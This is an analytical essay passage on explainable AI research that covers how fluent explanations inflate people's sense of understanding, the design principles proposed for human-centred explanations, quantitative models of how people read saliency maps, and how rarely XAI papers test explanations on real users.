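People felt that counterfactuals helped them more than their predictions justified, and something similar happens with other explanations. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues note that XAI systems often provide local explanations and leave users to work out a global understanding for themselves. They studied non-technical users of a system that predicted loan defaults, looking for the illusion of explanatory depth that Rozenblit and Keil had found with zippers and locks. The explanations were additive, like the bank's table of shares. Chromik and colleagues report that users' sense of understanding fell once it was put to the test. A bank that only asks applicants whether the table is clear would therefore record the higher sense of understanding they have before being tested.

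Language models make it easy to attach a fluent explanation to any chart. Aslanov (2025) reports in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI* that using ChatGPT to satisfy curiosity magnifies the illusion. In an experiment run in August 2026 for *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven XAI charts, including a SHAP plot of a patient's risk of death and a heatmap of a faulty circuit board. None of the charts was a counterfactual. Everyone rated all seven twice, once with the chart alone and once with an explanation written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the order varied between people.

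| Average rating (1–5) | Chart alone | Chart and written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "I understand how the model works" | 3.61 | 3.96 |
| Trust in the model's prediction | 3.76 | 4.01 |

The effect on ratings is well established. Perceived understanding rose for all seven charts, and excluding the 53 people who failed at least one attention or honesty check barely changed the results. An earlier sample of 63 people, who read explanations from the older model GPT-4o, showed gains at least as large. People who said they rarely used XAI tools gained most. However, 59 per cent of participants said they used such tools at least weekly, which is surprisingly high for people recruited on a general survey platform.

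No question tested whether people understood the models better, so we don't know if they did. Zemla and Corral moved ratings of understanding by more than a point out of seven by changing only a photograph, so a rise of a third of a point out of five could easily come from presentation. Reading times are also inconclusive. Pages with an explanation had six extra short sections of text, but people spent only about 5 per cent longer on them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The text may have saved them time working out the chart, or they may have skimmed it and felt reassured.

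The rise in trust is also hard to interpret. Truss and colleagues had instructed the language model to describe how each chart helps real users and to include improvements in accuracy where it had the figures. The text about the circuit board reported that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82 to 93 per cent, which gives readers a reason to trust the system even if they can't interpret the heatmap. Participants also didn't have to accept or reject any predictions, so the study can't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

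Nearly all of the gain in trust was statistically associated with the gain in perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues give two possible explanations. The text may have helped people understand the charts, or it may have sounded logical enough to make them think they understood when they didn't, which then increased their trust. They recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks for high-stakes uses.

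The bank could combine the two by adding a paragraph to some applicants' table of shares that correctly explains the comparison with the average applicant. Other applicants would get an equally fluent paragraph that wrongly says an extra 3 thousand of income would be enough. If both groups felt equally well informed, the bank would know to disregard their ratings of how informed they felt and check which group could predict the score.

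## Are the principles precise enough to build from?

An engineer writing the bank's next refusal letter would learn from the psychologists' lists that contrasts help and that the best explanation depends on the applicant, but not how many reasons to print or which to put first. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019) made this complaint in *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI*. They called the writings of Miller, Hoffman and Klein a rich body of work but found it unclear how anyone would apply them to a system that supports particular decisions. Many other researchers have published principles too, so the engineer also has to choose among lists.

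### 330 principles

Hughes, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, examined how far these lists overlap. They searched two databases for papers published before November 2023 and found 414 after removing duplicates. They kept the 35 that offered principles specifically for human-centred XAI. These contained 246 principles, but some combined two requirements, such as that an explanation be both timely and adapted to the reader's expertise. Splitting those brought the total to 330, of which 42 came from one paper by Sokol and Flach.

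Hughes and colleagues then sorted the principles into 43 codes and grouped the codes into four areas.

| Area | Principles | Share (%) | Largest code |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people think, their biases and their situation | 54 | 16 | Types of bias (8) |
| How to run the design process | 51 | 15 | Involve users and stakeholders (11) |
| Explanation techniques and content | 137 | 42 | Information used in the explanation (19) |
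| Characteristics of the finished system | 88 | 27 | Adaptable (15) |

Only 16 per cent of the principles concern the human side, which is strange for a field that calls itself human-centred. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the human and design areas need more research. The share depends on how the principles are sorted, though. They put adapting an explanation to its user under system characteristics, and encouraging users to question the output under techniques, but both could reasonably count as human.

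An outside researcher, who had not seen their answers, sorted the same principles using written descriptions of the codes. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.66. With so many codes, chance would produce agreement on only about 3 per cent of the principles, so the two sortings must have matched for roughly two thirds. By convention that is substantial agreement, but people who had the definitions still disagreed about a third of the time on what a principle required. Hughes and colleagues attribute this partly to the outside coder's background in human-computer interaction rather than XAI algorithms. But an engineer using the principles will usually know one of these fields better than the other, too.

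The review covers the wider literature and does not directly test the psychologists' lists. Hughes and colleagues discuss the 14 principles from Mueller and colleagues' paper as background, but that paper is not among the 35 they coded.

The complaint that there are too many principles is the weakest of the three. Each code covers nearly eight principles on average, so much of the literature is repetitive, and Hughes and colleagues reduce it to about 40 pieces of advice. The generality of the principles is a bigger problem. Hughes and colleagues summarise the advice on simplicity as saying that an explanation should have the correct level of complexity for its user and context, which doesn't tell an engineer what that level is. They concede that it is hard to say how to design for appropriate simplicity or how to measure it.

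They also define human-centred XAI as "a design process to support users' understanding of an AI system". Like the psychologists, they think explanations emerge from people's interactions with the system. The definition also says explanations should have at least one of ten characteristics, such as being accurate, consistent, interactive or appropriately simple. This would stop a vendor from calling SHAP alone human-centred. But it is a very loose standard for the result, because the bank's table of shares is already accurate and consistent.

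### When principles conflict

Some of the advice can conflict. One of the 35 papers recommends that explanations be complete and that they not overwhelm the user. The bank can do both because its formula has three inputs. With 300 inputs it couldn't, and neither principle specifies which should take priority.

To decide, the engineer has to know what the reader must be able to do after reading the explanation. An applicant needs to judge which changes would win approval. The bank could test letters that list two, five and ten factors, and choose the shortest one that lets nine in ten applicants judge correctly. A regulator looking for discrimination needs every input, however long the list. Stating the purpose therefore removes the conflict in principle, but the engineer still has to run a test to find the number of factors.

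Another conflict is easier to settle. Sokol and Flach want explanations to include surprising features, such as a rare value, because these draw attention to something worth examining. A different paper recommends that explanations be familiar. Hughes and colleagues reconcile the two by applying familiarity to the layout and surprise to the content. If the layout stays the same, unusual content stands out. A loan officer who always sees the three shares in the same order will more easily notice an odd figure.

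Hughes and colleagues expect further trade-offs, such as between quick and traceable explanations in an emergency, and ask for guidance on which characteristics matter when. Until that guidance exists, the general principles are most useful for ruling designs out. For example, the warning that people may not engage with explanations is enough to reject a plan in which officers study six coloured bars for every file in four minutes, but it doesn't help designers choose between two designs that are both consistent with it.

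### Matching biases to what the screen shows

Wang and colleagues tried to close this gap by comparing what XAI methods can produce with how people should reason and how they actually do. The most usable part of their framework deals with four biases in medical diagnosis.

| Bias | What goes wrong | What the system should show |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | A doctor goes by resemblance and misses a condition that fits better | Typical patients for each diagnosis, and how this patient differs |
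| Availability | Memorable diseases seem more common than they are | How common each diagnosis is in the data |
| Anchoring | The doctor settles on a diagnosis too early | Evidence for several diagnoses, and changes in the data that would alter the prediction |
| Confirmation | The doctor looks only for support | The patient's findings before the AI's diagnosis |

An engineer can build from this table. If loan officers overrate the risk of student loans because they remember one spectacular default, the engineer can follow the second row and show them the share of such borrowers who repay. That share was 90 per cent among the bank's borderline applicants.

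The last row contradicts the common advice to open with a short answer and offer details on request. Wang and colleagues draw on research in which expert doctors tended to reason from findings to a diagnosis, while novices guessed a diagnosis and then looked for findings to match. A screen that opens with the AI's diagnosis encourages everyone to work like a novice. This claim is specific enough to test. If half the doctors in a study saw the findings first and half saw the diagnosis first, the first group should accept fewer of the AI's mistakes.

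Wang and colleagues did not run that comparison. They built a diagnostic tool from real intensive-care records. Its model used 833 measures derived from 17 vital signs. Fourteen hospital doctors then diagnosed one or two patients each while thinking aloud, in sessions of about half an hour. Most chose not to look at the AI's diagnosis until they had formed their own. One doctor saw that the AI was right about the first patient, started from its diagnosis for the second, and went wrong. That fits the theory, but it is only one case. Buçinca and colleagues' finding that people overrelied on AI less when they answered first is better evidence for a similar idea.

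The doctors also used the tool in ways the team had not planned. They didn't trust how the software had calculated the similarity scores for past patients, so they ignored the scores and compared the vital signs themselves. They wanted to know how common a diagnosis was among patients like theirs, not just in the whole dataset. One thought the chart contradicted itself because the two blood-pressure readings pushed the prediction of a heart attack in opposite directions. Theory had helped the team decide what information to show, but they had to watch doctors use the tool to learn how to present it.

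*EUCA* (2021), a competing framework for designers, criticises theory-driven work of this kind as abstract and short on practical guidance. The criticism seems too harsh for the table of biases but fair for the rest, since psychologists have catalogued more than 50 such shortcuts in thinking and designers still have to find out which ones affect their users. Liao and Varshney call theory-driven XAI hugely promising, but see turning theories into design methods as its main challenge.

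Hughes and colleagues included this framework among their 35 papers, and their sorting shows that a list can hide how principles are related. They filed the advice against settling too early under types of bias and the what-if explanations under types of explanation, so readers of the list cannot see that the explanations are meant to prevent settling too early.

### An equation for what people infer

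Wang and colleagues' table predicts at most the direction of an effect. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) wanted to predict its size, at least for saliency maps. They assume that people expect an AI system to classify an image as they would themselves, and that people compare a saliency map with the map they would have drawn to justify each possible answer.

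Let x be the image, e the saliency map and c a label the AI might have chosen. By Bayes' rule, the viewer's belief after seeing the map is

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / sum over all labels c′ of p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

P(c | x) is the belief before seeing the map. The other term, p(e | c, x), measures how well the map fits the label:

p(e | c, x) = λ exp[ −λ (1 − sim(e, e_c)) ]

Here e_c is the map people would draw for label c, and λ sets how sharply the fit falls as the two maps diverge. The exponential shape comes from Roger Shepard's law of generalisation, a classic result about how readily people extend what they know about one thing to something similar. For similarity, Yang and colleagues multiply the two maps pixel by pixel and adjust for their overall strength:

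sim(e, e_c) = sum of e_i e_c,i / [ √(sum of e_i²) × √(sum of e_c,i²) ]

When there are only two possible labels, A and B, these formulas reduce to something simpler:

odds of A after = odds of A before × exp[ λ (sim(e, e_A) − sim(e, e_B)) ]

Suppose a photograph, divided into four regions, shows a quill pen beside a toaster, and viewers think there is a 30 per cent chance that the AI answered "quill". The saliency map highlights the first two regions equally, so e = (1, 1, 0, 0). People would highlight only the first region for "quill", which gives a similarity of 1/√2, or 0.71, and the last two for "toaster", which gives 0. If λ is 3, the odds of "quill" rise by a factor of about 8.4, from 0.43 to 3.6, and the probability rises from 30 to 78 per cent.

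If people would highlight the same regions for both labels, the exponent would be zero and the map would have no effect, however neatly it outlined an object. The equation therefore makes the principle of contrast measurable, because a map can inform people only to the extent that it fits one label better than the other.

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 images, 30 of which a neural network had classified correctly and 59 wrongly. Participants chose which of two labels they thought the network had given each image. The analysis included 41 people who saw only the images and 46 who also saw saliency maps. Other participants marked the regions they thought important for each label, and the researchers averaged these drawings to get the maps that people would expect.

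Without saliency maps, people picked the correct label 73 per cent of the time, which suggests that they expected the network to label images as they would. The maps improved people's predictions of the network's answer by about 14 percentage points when the network was wrong, but made those predictions slightly worse when it was right. The maps reduced the accuracy of predictions on 33 of the 89 images.

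The theory's predictions for individual images correlated strongly with people's answers (0.86, where 1 is perfect), partly because the researchers took its starting beliefs from the group without maps. A stricter test compares the full theory with those starting beliefs alone. The full theory's average squared error was lower by 0.014, which is about the squared error of a prediction that misses by 12 percentage points. So the equation improves the predictions, but modestly. Replacing its measure of similarity with a cruder one, the total difference between pixels, raised the error by only 0.005.

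Averaging the drawings may also hide differences between viewers. In one of the drawing groups, the researchers excluded 95 of 160 people because their drawings differed too much from the consensus. They presumed these people hadn't been paying attention, and the results held under the stricter rule they had registered in advance. But the equation describes a typical viewer, and someone who looks for different things in a picture may draw different conclusions from the same map.

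A developer could use the theory to find misleading maps before any user sees them. Collecting the drawings takes about as many people as a small user study, but the developer could reuse the drawings to compare any number of saliency methods on the same images. The theory predicts what people think the AI answered, but not whether they will follow that answer, and Buçinca and colleagues found that results from such proxy tasks can mislead. The theory also doesn't yet cover tables such as the bank's, for which someone would first have to work out what makes two sets of shares feel similar.

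### Three stages of understanding

*See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of explanation but makes looser predictions. Its model, CUE (Cognitive Understanding of Explanations), divides understanding into three stages and names a property of the explanation that supports each one. Legibility helps people perceive the parts, readability helps them take in the content, and interpretability helps them draw conclusions about the AI.

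The bank could use these stages to work out why applicants misunderstand the table of shares. If it printed the shares as red and green bars, a colour-blind applicant might not be able to tell them apart. Another applicant might see the bars clearly but not realise that they compare people with the average. A third might understand the comparison and still conclude that they should work on their income. Each problem needs a different fix, and a larger font would help with neither of the last two.

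Labarta and colleagues tested the model by changing the colours of heatmaps, a common form of saliency map. They recruited 455 people online, of whom 78 reported a visual impairment, usually colour blindness. Everyone saw three colour schemes and judged from 16 heatmaps whether an AI had classified images correctly. One of the schemes, Cividis, was designed with people with colour-vision deficiencies in mind.

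Accuracy averaged 51.4 per cent, barely better than guessing, and did not differ significantly between colour schemes. People with impaired vision reported less confidence, more effort and lower efficiency than the others. Cividis did not close these gaps, and the efficiency gap was about twice as large with Cividis (0.52, where 0 means no difference) as with an ordinary blue, white and red scheme (0.25).

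Labarta and colleagues overstate their results when they say the effect of legibility on people's experience validates their model. They simply assigned effort to perception and confidence to comprehension, and since all the ratings moved together, the data can't show that these are separate stages. They also take the steady accuracy as a sign that interpretation was unaffected, but accuracy can hardly fall when people are guessing. A designer who relied on the model would probably have chosen Cividis. Participants who performed near chance were on average 73 per cent confident, which may be the study's most useful number, though Labarta and colleagues make little of it.

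### Ten principles for explanations that talk

Language models give designers options that the older lists barely considered, such as explanations that answer follow-up questions. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* offers ten principles for what it calls Explanatory AI, systems meant to help people see why a recommendation makes sense in their work, more than how the software computed it. The principles draw on theories of explanation, the German home care study with six nursing staff, and interviews with six AI experts.

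| Requirement | Principles |
|---|---|
| Help people make sense of the recommendation | Offer one mode for getting a task done and another for learning; give reasons in the profession's own terms |
| Communicate as people do | Tell a coherent story; let users ask questions |
| Be plausible in context | Use the field's knowledge without misstating the basis of the decision; check more strictly where mistakes cost more |
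| Adapt to the person | Adjust vocabulary, depth and language; offer text, speech or pictures |
| Limit mental effort | Reveal detail in layers; show what matters for the decision first |

Each principle specifies a kind of user, what the system should provide, and the intended result. For example, people under time pressure should get layers of detail they can open when they want, so they save effort but can still go deeper. This is more useful to an engineer than "be simple" because it includes a mechanism and the conditions for using it.

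The paper's best contribution to precision is a limit on simplification. A system may leave out secondary factors, but it must never give a reason that the model or source doesn't support. It should normally withhold any explanation it can't verify. Under this rule, the bank's letter could omit years employed, but it could not tell the applicant that an extra 3 thousand in income would be enough. An engineer could check every generated letter against the formula for errors of that kind.

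Other conflicts remain open. Simplifying an explanation for a trainee may remove an important qualification, and the trainee is the person least able to notice. A layer of detail that stays closed to save effort may contain a warning a nurse needs. The paper discusses both cases and recommends balancing the principles according to the stakes, but it deliberately sets no thresholds. Nobody has built or tested a system that follows the ten principles, and no nurse has evaluated the accompanying illustrations of nursing apps. The principles also can't be used to predict how much more people will understand. The advice to tell a coherent story most needs testing, because fluent text can make people feel better informed than they are.

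### Simulating the reader of a table

The newest attempts at precision deal with the kind of explanation the bank uses. *CoAX* (Lim, 2026) examines how people use lists of important features and tables of shares to predict an AI's decisions. Lim first asked people how they reasoned, then wrote a small program for each strategy and compared its answers with the decisions of another group. The programs matched people's decisions better than standard machine-learning stand-ins did. Designers can also use the programs to see which strategies lead people astray, which they would have to discover for themselves if they had only a general principle about context.

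*Rules or Weights?* (2026) does something similar for global explanations, comparing decision trees with lists of weights. Its simulated user has limited memory and gathers noisy evidence until there is enough to favour one answer, so the model predicts both how likely each answer is and how long the user takes to reach it. A bank whose officers have four minutes for each file could use such a model to estimate whether they would have time to work through the formula's weights or would do better with a short set of rules.

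Simulated readers cost little to run, so the engineer could test a hundred versions of the refusal letter on them and show only the best three to real applicants. The simulation would have to include the strategy that causes the trouble, reading the largest share as advice. If Lim's method of asking people how they reason didn't reveal that strategy, all hundred versions would pass the simulated test.

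## How often explainable AI research involves people

Most explainable AI (XAI) papers involve neither real nor simulated users. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of recent conference papers, 11 per cent claimed to run a user study, in which people use or judge explanations and researchers measure their responses. About 4 per cent claimed to simulate users, which doesn't remove the need to test explanations on real people.

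Other reviewers report very different figures. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of papers with user studies at 0.7 per cent. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) puts it at 22 per cent. The small check by Miller, Howe and Sonenberg for *Explainable AI* works out at 29 per cent.

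| Papers counted | Years | How the reviewers found them | Number | With a user study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers on a workshop's reading list | 1991–2017 | People in the field suggested them | 14 | 29% (4) |
| Papers introducing an XAI method at 12 conferences | 2014–2020 | Words in the title | 312 | 22% (about 69) |
| XAI papers at three machine-learning conferences | 2023–2025 | Words in the abstract, then a language model's judgement | 617 | 11% (about 66) |
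| XAI papers in Scopus, a database of research publications | About ten years | Words in the title or abstract | 18,254 | 0.7% (128) |

The sample in the first row is too small to support strong conclusions, and Miller, Howe and Sonenberg offered it only as an illustration. Suh and colleagues misreport it, writing that none of 23 papers published at the workshop included any empirical testing. The 23 were a list of related work on the workshop's website. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg set one aside, judged five to be off topic, and found that three others were reviews or position papers with nothing to test. Of the remaining 14, four reported experiments with people, including a paper on LIME.

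### New methods at the main conferences

Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers from 12 leading computer-science conferences for words such as "explain" and "interpret", and found 312 papers that introduced a method for explaining a machine-learning model. A third of these offered only anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that looked reasonable and that the researchers may have picked for that reason. User studies appeared in 22 per cent of the papers. Fewer than a quarter of those studies involved experts in a real application, or about 16 papers, 5 per cent of the total. Keane and colleagues found a similar share of user studies for counterfactual methods, at 25 papers out of 117.

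The share of papers with user studies stayed at around 20 per cent from 2016 to 2020, while computed evaluation became slightly more common. But the number of user studies grew quickly. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) lists 6 papers with XAI user studies from 2018, 19 from 2019, 46 from 2020 and 84 from 2021. The two findings are compatible if XAI research as a whole grew about as quickly.

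Moshkovitz and colleagues got their more recent figure by having the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the leading machine-learning conferences. Based on its answers, 77 per cent of the papers claimed to propose a new method. Fifty-six per cent claimed to test faithfulness, five times as many as claimed a user study.

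The researchers checked 25 randomly chosen answers and agreed with 22. That is little more than one check per question, and the implied error rate of 12 per cent is higher than the share of papers with user studies. That share is probably more reliable than the check suggests, because it is fairly easy to see whether a paper reports a user study. It also varied little across six conferences, from 9 to 11 per cent, although a model that made the same mistake everywhere would produce steady figures too.

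The two reviews do not establish that user testing has halved since 2020, because Nauta and colleagues included conferences on computer vision, language and web search, where researchers may test on people more often. Moshkovitz and colleagues applied the same questions to papers from one vision conference and one language conference in 2025, and got 19 and 20 per cent. These results are close to the older figure, but they are weak evidence because they correspond to only 5 of 26 papers and 11 of 56.

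The subject matter also differs. About a fifth of the 617 papers were mainly about mechanistic interpretability. Nearly a third, including some of the same papers, were about explanations based on concepts, such as stripes or wheels, that a network appears to use. Much of this work is meant for specialists who study networks rather than for lay people such as borrowers.

Neither review covers conferences on human-computer interaction, where Moshkovitz and colleagues say user studies are more common. Nauta and colleagues also excluded from this count 49 papers that applied or evaluated existing methods. This exclusion matters because researchers often test a method long after someone else invented it, as when fraud analysts tried LIME and SHAP. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) found 52 publications with user studies of saliency maps. The study was the main contribution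 in nearly half of them and an addition to a technical paper in the rest.

So the 22 per cent is the share of new methods that were tested on people in the paper that introduced them. The share that anyone ever tests on people could be higher, and none of these reviews measures it. But independent researchers are unlikely to keep up with the number of new methods. If 77 per cent of the 617 papers proposed something new, three conferences produced about 475 new methods in roughly two years. Researchers took about eight years to publish those 52 papers with user studies of saliency maps, which are among the best-known explanations in the field.

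### Where the 0.7 per cent comes from

Suh and colleagues worked with a professional librarian to search titles and abstracts in Scopus for the abbreviation "XAI", or for a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" close to "AI" or "machine learning". They found 18,254 papers, then kept only those in which "human" or "user" came just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview".

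| Step | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Words about explainable AI in the title or abstract | 18,254 |
| Words about evaluation by people as well | 253 |
| On topic | 237 |
| Reported a test of the method on people | 128 |

Three people scored each of the 253 papers. Nobody opened the other 18,001, which are counted as untested in the headline figure because of the wording of their abstracts. The search terms do not include "study" or "participants", so an abstract that said "we ran a user study with 199 participants" would fail the search unless it also contained one of the listed phrases. A paper about training a model on human feedback could pass, and would then lower the success rate among the 237.

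The other two conference reviews offer a check on this result. Nauta and colleagues' percentages imply about 69 papers with user studies, and Moshkovitz and colleagues' imply about 66 more, with no overlap because the reviews cover different years. Without ICLR 2025, which may have been too late for Suh and colleagues' search, the total is still about 117 papers from a handful of conferences. It is hard to believe that all other journals and conferences added only 11 more.

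Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 XAI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. Some of the difference may be due to scope, because Suh and colleagues excluded workshop papers and papers not in English, and they counted only tests of the method a paper proposed, so an experiment on someone else's method might not count. But the yearly list in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* had already reached 220 papers by July 2022, and its search did include the phrase "user study".

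The 18,254 papers are also an odd denominator because they include any paper whose abstract mentions explainable AI, such as one by a hospital team that uses SHAP to report which measurements predict readmission. Suh and colleagues accept that papers using explanations for scientific discovery may not need a user study, but they assume without counting that such papers are a small minority. The search also misses papers that call their subject "interpretable neural networks" without mentioning AI or machine learning nearby. Some of the missing user studies are probably in papers like these.

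Dividing Pičulin and colleagues' 607 by 18,254 gives 3.3 per cent. This may be more accurate for XAI papers of all kinds, but it combines two collections that different teams selected differently. Suh and colleagues say that if their search were wrong by a factor of ten, the share would still be only 7 per cent. Their main point holds even with that correction, since in every count in the first table at least seven papers in ten have no user study. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected 40 or perhaps 30 per cent.

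Suh and colleagues wanted to know how many papers that claim people can understand their explanations support that claim with evidence. They report that nearly half do not. But they identified the claims by looking for phrases such as "user evaluation". A paper whose abstract promised explanations that "anyone can understand" would not be among the 237 papers they identified unless it also used one of those phrases, so we still don't know how many papers make the claim without evidence.

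In some of the papers that failed, researchers said their method was explainable by design and needed no test. In others, they compared the method's output with labels that people had written earlier, or had trained it on data from people, and regarded that as enough. In the bank's case, the comparison with labels would be like asking a few loan officers to mark the most important figures on old applications, then checking that the table of shares identified the same ones, without any applicant reading the table.

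These figures don't establish how many XAI papers should involve people. Suh and colleagues compare XAI with medicine, where a company would never distribute a new drug without clinical trials. The comparison fits the bank's letter, which goes to real applicants, better than it fits most conference papers, since chemists also publish many compounds that never reach a patient. Doshi-Velez and Kim allowed computed evaluation for methods that aren't yet mature, and by that standard a field could be healthy with far fewer than 100 per cent of its papers tested with people. A count of the explanations that organisations already show to people, and of how many were tried out first, would better indicate whether there is cause for concern.

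### What the user studies are like

These counts include papers with very poor studies. Among Suh and colleagues' 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part and three gave only an approximate number. Many recruited college students, even when the intended users were pilots or doctors, and several relied on two or three experts. Some researchers simply asked participants whether the output was explainable, yes or no. Others asked them to choose between the new method and an obviously worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors.

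Pičulin and colleagues similarly report that most of the studies in their 607 papers fell short in several ways, including reproducibility, comparison with a baseline, use of placebo explanations, and resemblance to real users and settings.

A baseline measures how well people do without the explanation. If loan officers catch 60 per cent of the formula's mistakes with the table of shares, the bank can't tell whether the table helped unless it knows how many they catch without it. A placebo explanation looks like a reason but contains no useful information. For example, the bank could write, "We refused your application because our system calculated a score below the required level," which is true of every refused applicant.

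*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that comparing an explanation with no explanation is a flawed test, because nearly any explanation that isn't obviously false will raise satisfaction. It proposes placebos as a better comparison. Suppose applicants rate their satisfaction at 2.8 out of 5 with a bare refusal, 3.5 with the placebo sentence and 3.6 with the table of shares. Without the placebo, researchers would credit the table with a gain of 0.8, although only 0.1 of it comes from what the table contains.

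The same thing can happen when researchers measure performance, as it did with the random highlights in fake hotel reviews and the sham explanations for fraud analysts. Both teams detected this only because they included a sham condition, which few researchers do, according to Pičulin and colleagues. If that is right, many published successes may show only that people like to receive a reason, and the share of papers with informative user studies is well below any figure in the first table.

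### Citing psychology and using it

Researchers can test explanations on people without drawing on psychology, or the reverse. The psychologists complain that both are neglected, but nearly all the counts measure only how often researchers test explanations on people.

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg counted a paper as drawing on social science if it cited research on how people explain things and that research included experiments with people. They could not trace the reference in one on-topic paper. Of the other 16, they report in the text that four met this condition, but their table shows five. They gave the top score only to papers that used such research to derive an algorithm for generating explanations. The only on-topic paper to receive it was a survey of explanation in case-based reasoning, which solves new problems by looking up similar old ones.

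The detailed scores show a pattern that they don't discuss. Five papers cited this research and four others reported an experiment with people, but none did both. Two of the five were a survey and a position paper with nothing to test, and with numbers this small the pattern may be chance. Still, using one score as a stand-in for the other would have picked out only the wrong papers.

Although LIME's inventors scored zero for social science, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg single them out for praise because they used a series of experiments to work out their own account of how people judge explanations. Miller and his colleagues add that many researchers can't do this or don't need to, and that published psychology is a sound place for those researchers to start.

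Of the 253 papers in Suh and colleagues' study, 11 (about 4 per cent) cited *Explainable AI*, and six of those 11 had tested their method on people. This citation count is a poor measure of how many researchers use psychology, because the psychological findings are in Miller's separate survey, and researchers could also have drawn directly on Hilton or Lombrozo. Suh and colleagues considered scoring the papers for their use of social science but postponed it, partly because they found the 2017 criteria unclear about which computer-science papers should count.

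*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) provides better evidence. It surveyed 97 papers that had all tested explanations on people, analysed what they cited and which later papers cited them, and named the cognitive and psychological sciences among the areas researchers had neglected. If that is right, persuading more machine-learning researchers to run user studies would not by itself lead them to the psychologists' principles.

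References are an indirect measure of whether researchers use the principles. A researcher can cite Miller's survey and then build a bar chart that follows none of them, while another can follow the principle of exploration by letting users try out different inputs, just because it seemed sensible. To count how often the principles are used, reviewers would have to look at the designs, as Hoffman, Klein and Mueller's team did when it scored 34 systems on its scorecard.

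In their review, Nauta and colleagues list 12 properties of a good explanation. They draw on Miller's survey for several of these, including contrast, relevance to the user's needs, and control (whether people can correct or interact with an explanation). They also record which properties researchers had measured by computer in 361 papers. Only four papers measured relevance to the user, and two measured whether feedback from people improved the explanations. More than 60 checked whether explanations agreed with what people who know the subject would expect, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. These figures leave out user studies, in which researchers may have examined relevance and control directly.

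Interaction is somewhat more common in the recent conference papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify these papers, and 18 per cent were labelled as claiming to study interactive explanations. A smaller share claimed to run a user study, so at least some researchers are building interactive explanations without reporting that they tested them with users.

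## Why machine-learning research underuses the principles

Counts of papers show how rarely researchers test explanations on people or draw on psychology, but not why. Critics have proposed many reasons, some for skipping user studies and others for skipping psychology. Researchers often run user studies without drawing on psychology, or the reverse, so a reason for one omission may do little to explain the other.

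### Unfamiliar methods and separate fields

Mueller and colleagues find it understandable that many AI developers know little about designing for users. Someone trained in computer science may not expect a borrower to read a comparison with the average as advice, or know how to find out whether borrowers do. Miller calls most work in the field "ignorant of the social sciences" in the abstract of a talk printed in *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018). But in *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg don't think it feasible for AI researchers to master, on top of their own field, the several hundred articles on explanation that social scientists have written for other readers.

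The best evidence that researchers don't know the principles is that *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* found "hardly any insights from cognitive or social sciences" in the 97 papers with user studies it reviewed. These researchers cared enough about users to recruit some, so indifference to people can't be the reason. But a missing reference doesn't prove ignorance, because a researcher may have read Miller's survey and seen no use for it. An experiment could separate these two explanations by giving half of a group of developers a short course on the psychology of explanation, then asking all of them to design a refusal letter. If the trained developers still produced tables of each factor's share of the decision, ignorance would not be the main obstacle.

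Interface designers may also know too little about machine learning to choose an explanation method or anticipate its limitations, according to *Development of a persuasive User Experience Research (UXR) Point of View* (Naiseh, Dogan and colleagues, 2025). At the bank, the software team may understand SHAP but not the applicants, and the team that writes the letters may have the opposite problem.

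Separate conferences help keep these groups apart. Moshkovitz and colleagues observe that research on human-computer interaction usually ties an explanation to what its user is trying to do, while machine-learning research often doesn't. Terminology is also inconsistent. Srinivas notes that some people use "explainable AI" and "interpretability" interchangeably, while others give them strictly different meanings. Moshkovitz and colleagues reserve "XAI" for post-hoc methods, but the language model that sorted their 617 papers put only a quarter in that category and half under models that are interpretable by construction. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) found that terminology varied more among researchers than among practitioners.

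The separation between human-computer interaction and AI helps explain why user studies are rarer at machine-learning conferences, but not why psychology is neglected, because the 97 papers came from researchers in both fields. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) finds that even among the empirical studies it reviews, few first established what users needed, for example through interviews, and then designed an explanation to match. Most started from a question the researchers had chosen.

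### What 34 researchers and practitioners reported

Moshkovitz and colleagues asked people with direct experience of XAI to describe a recent project. They received 43 responses and set aside nine from people who had used only interpretable models. Of the other 34 respondents, 24 worked in academia and six in industry. Respondents could give more than one answer to a question.

| Question | Answer | Share (%) | People |
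|---|---|---|---|
| Why did you choose the method? | Easy to implement or well documented | 52.9 | 18 |
| | Popular | 47.1 | 16 |
| | Backed by rigorous research and testing | 29.4 | 10 |
| | User-friendly interface for the end user | 23.5 | 8 |
| How did you check that the explanations were correct? | Compared them with expert knowledge | 44.1 | 15 |
| | Sanity checks | 38.2 | 13 |
| | Quantitative metric | 35.3 | 12 |
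| | User study | 11.8 | 4 |
| | Did not check | 23.5 | 8 |
| What was difficult? | Knowing how to check the quality of explanations | 44.1 | 15 |
| | Understanding the results or explaining them to end users | 44.1 | 15 |
| | Fitting the method into existing work | 38.2 | 13 |

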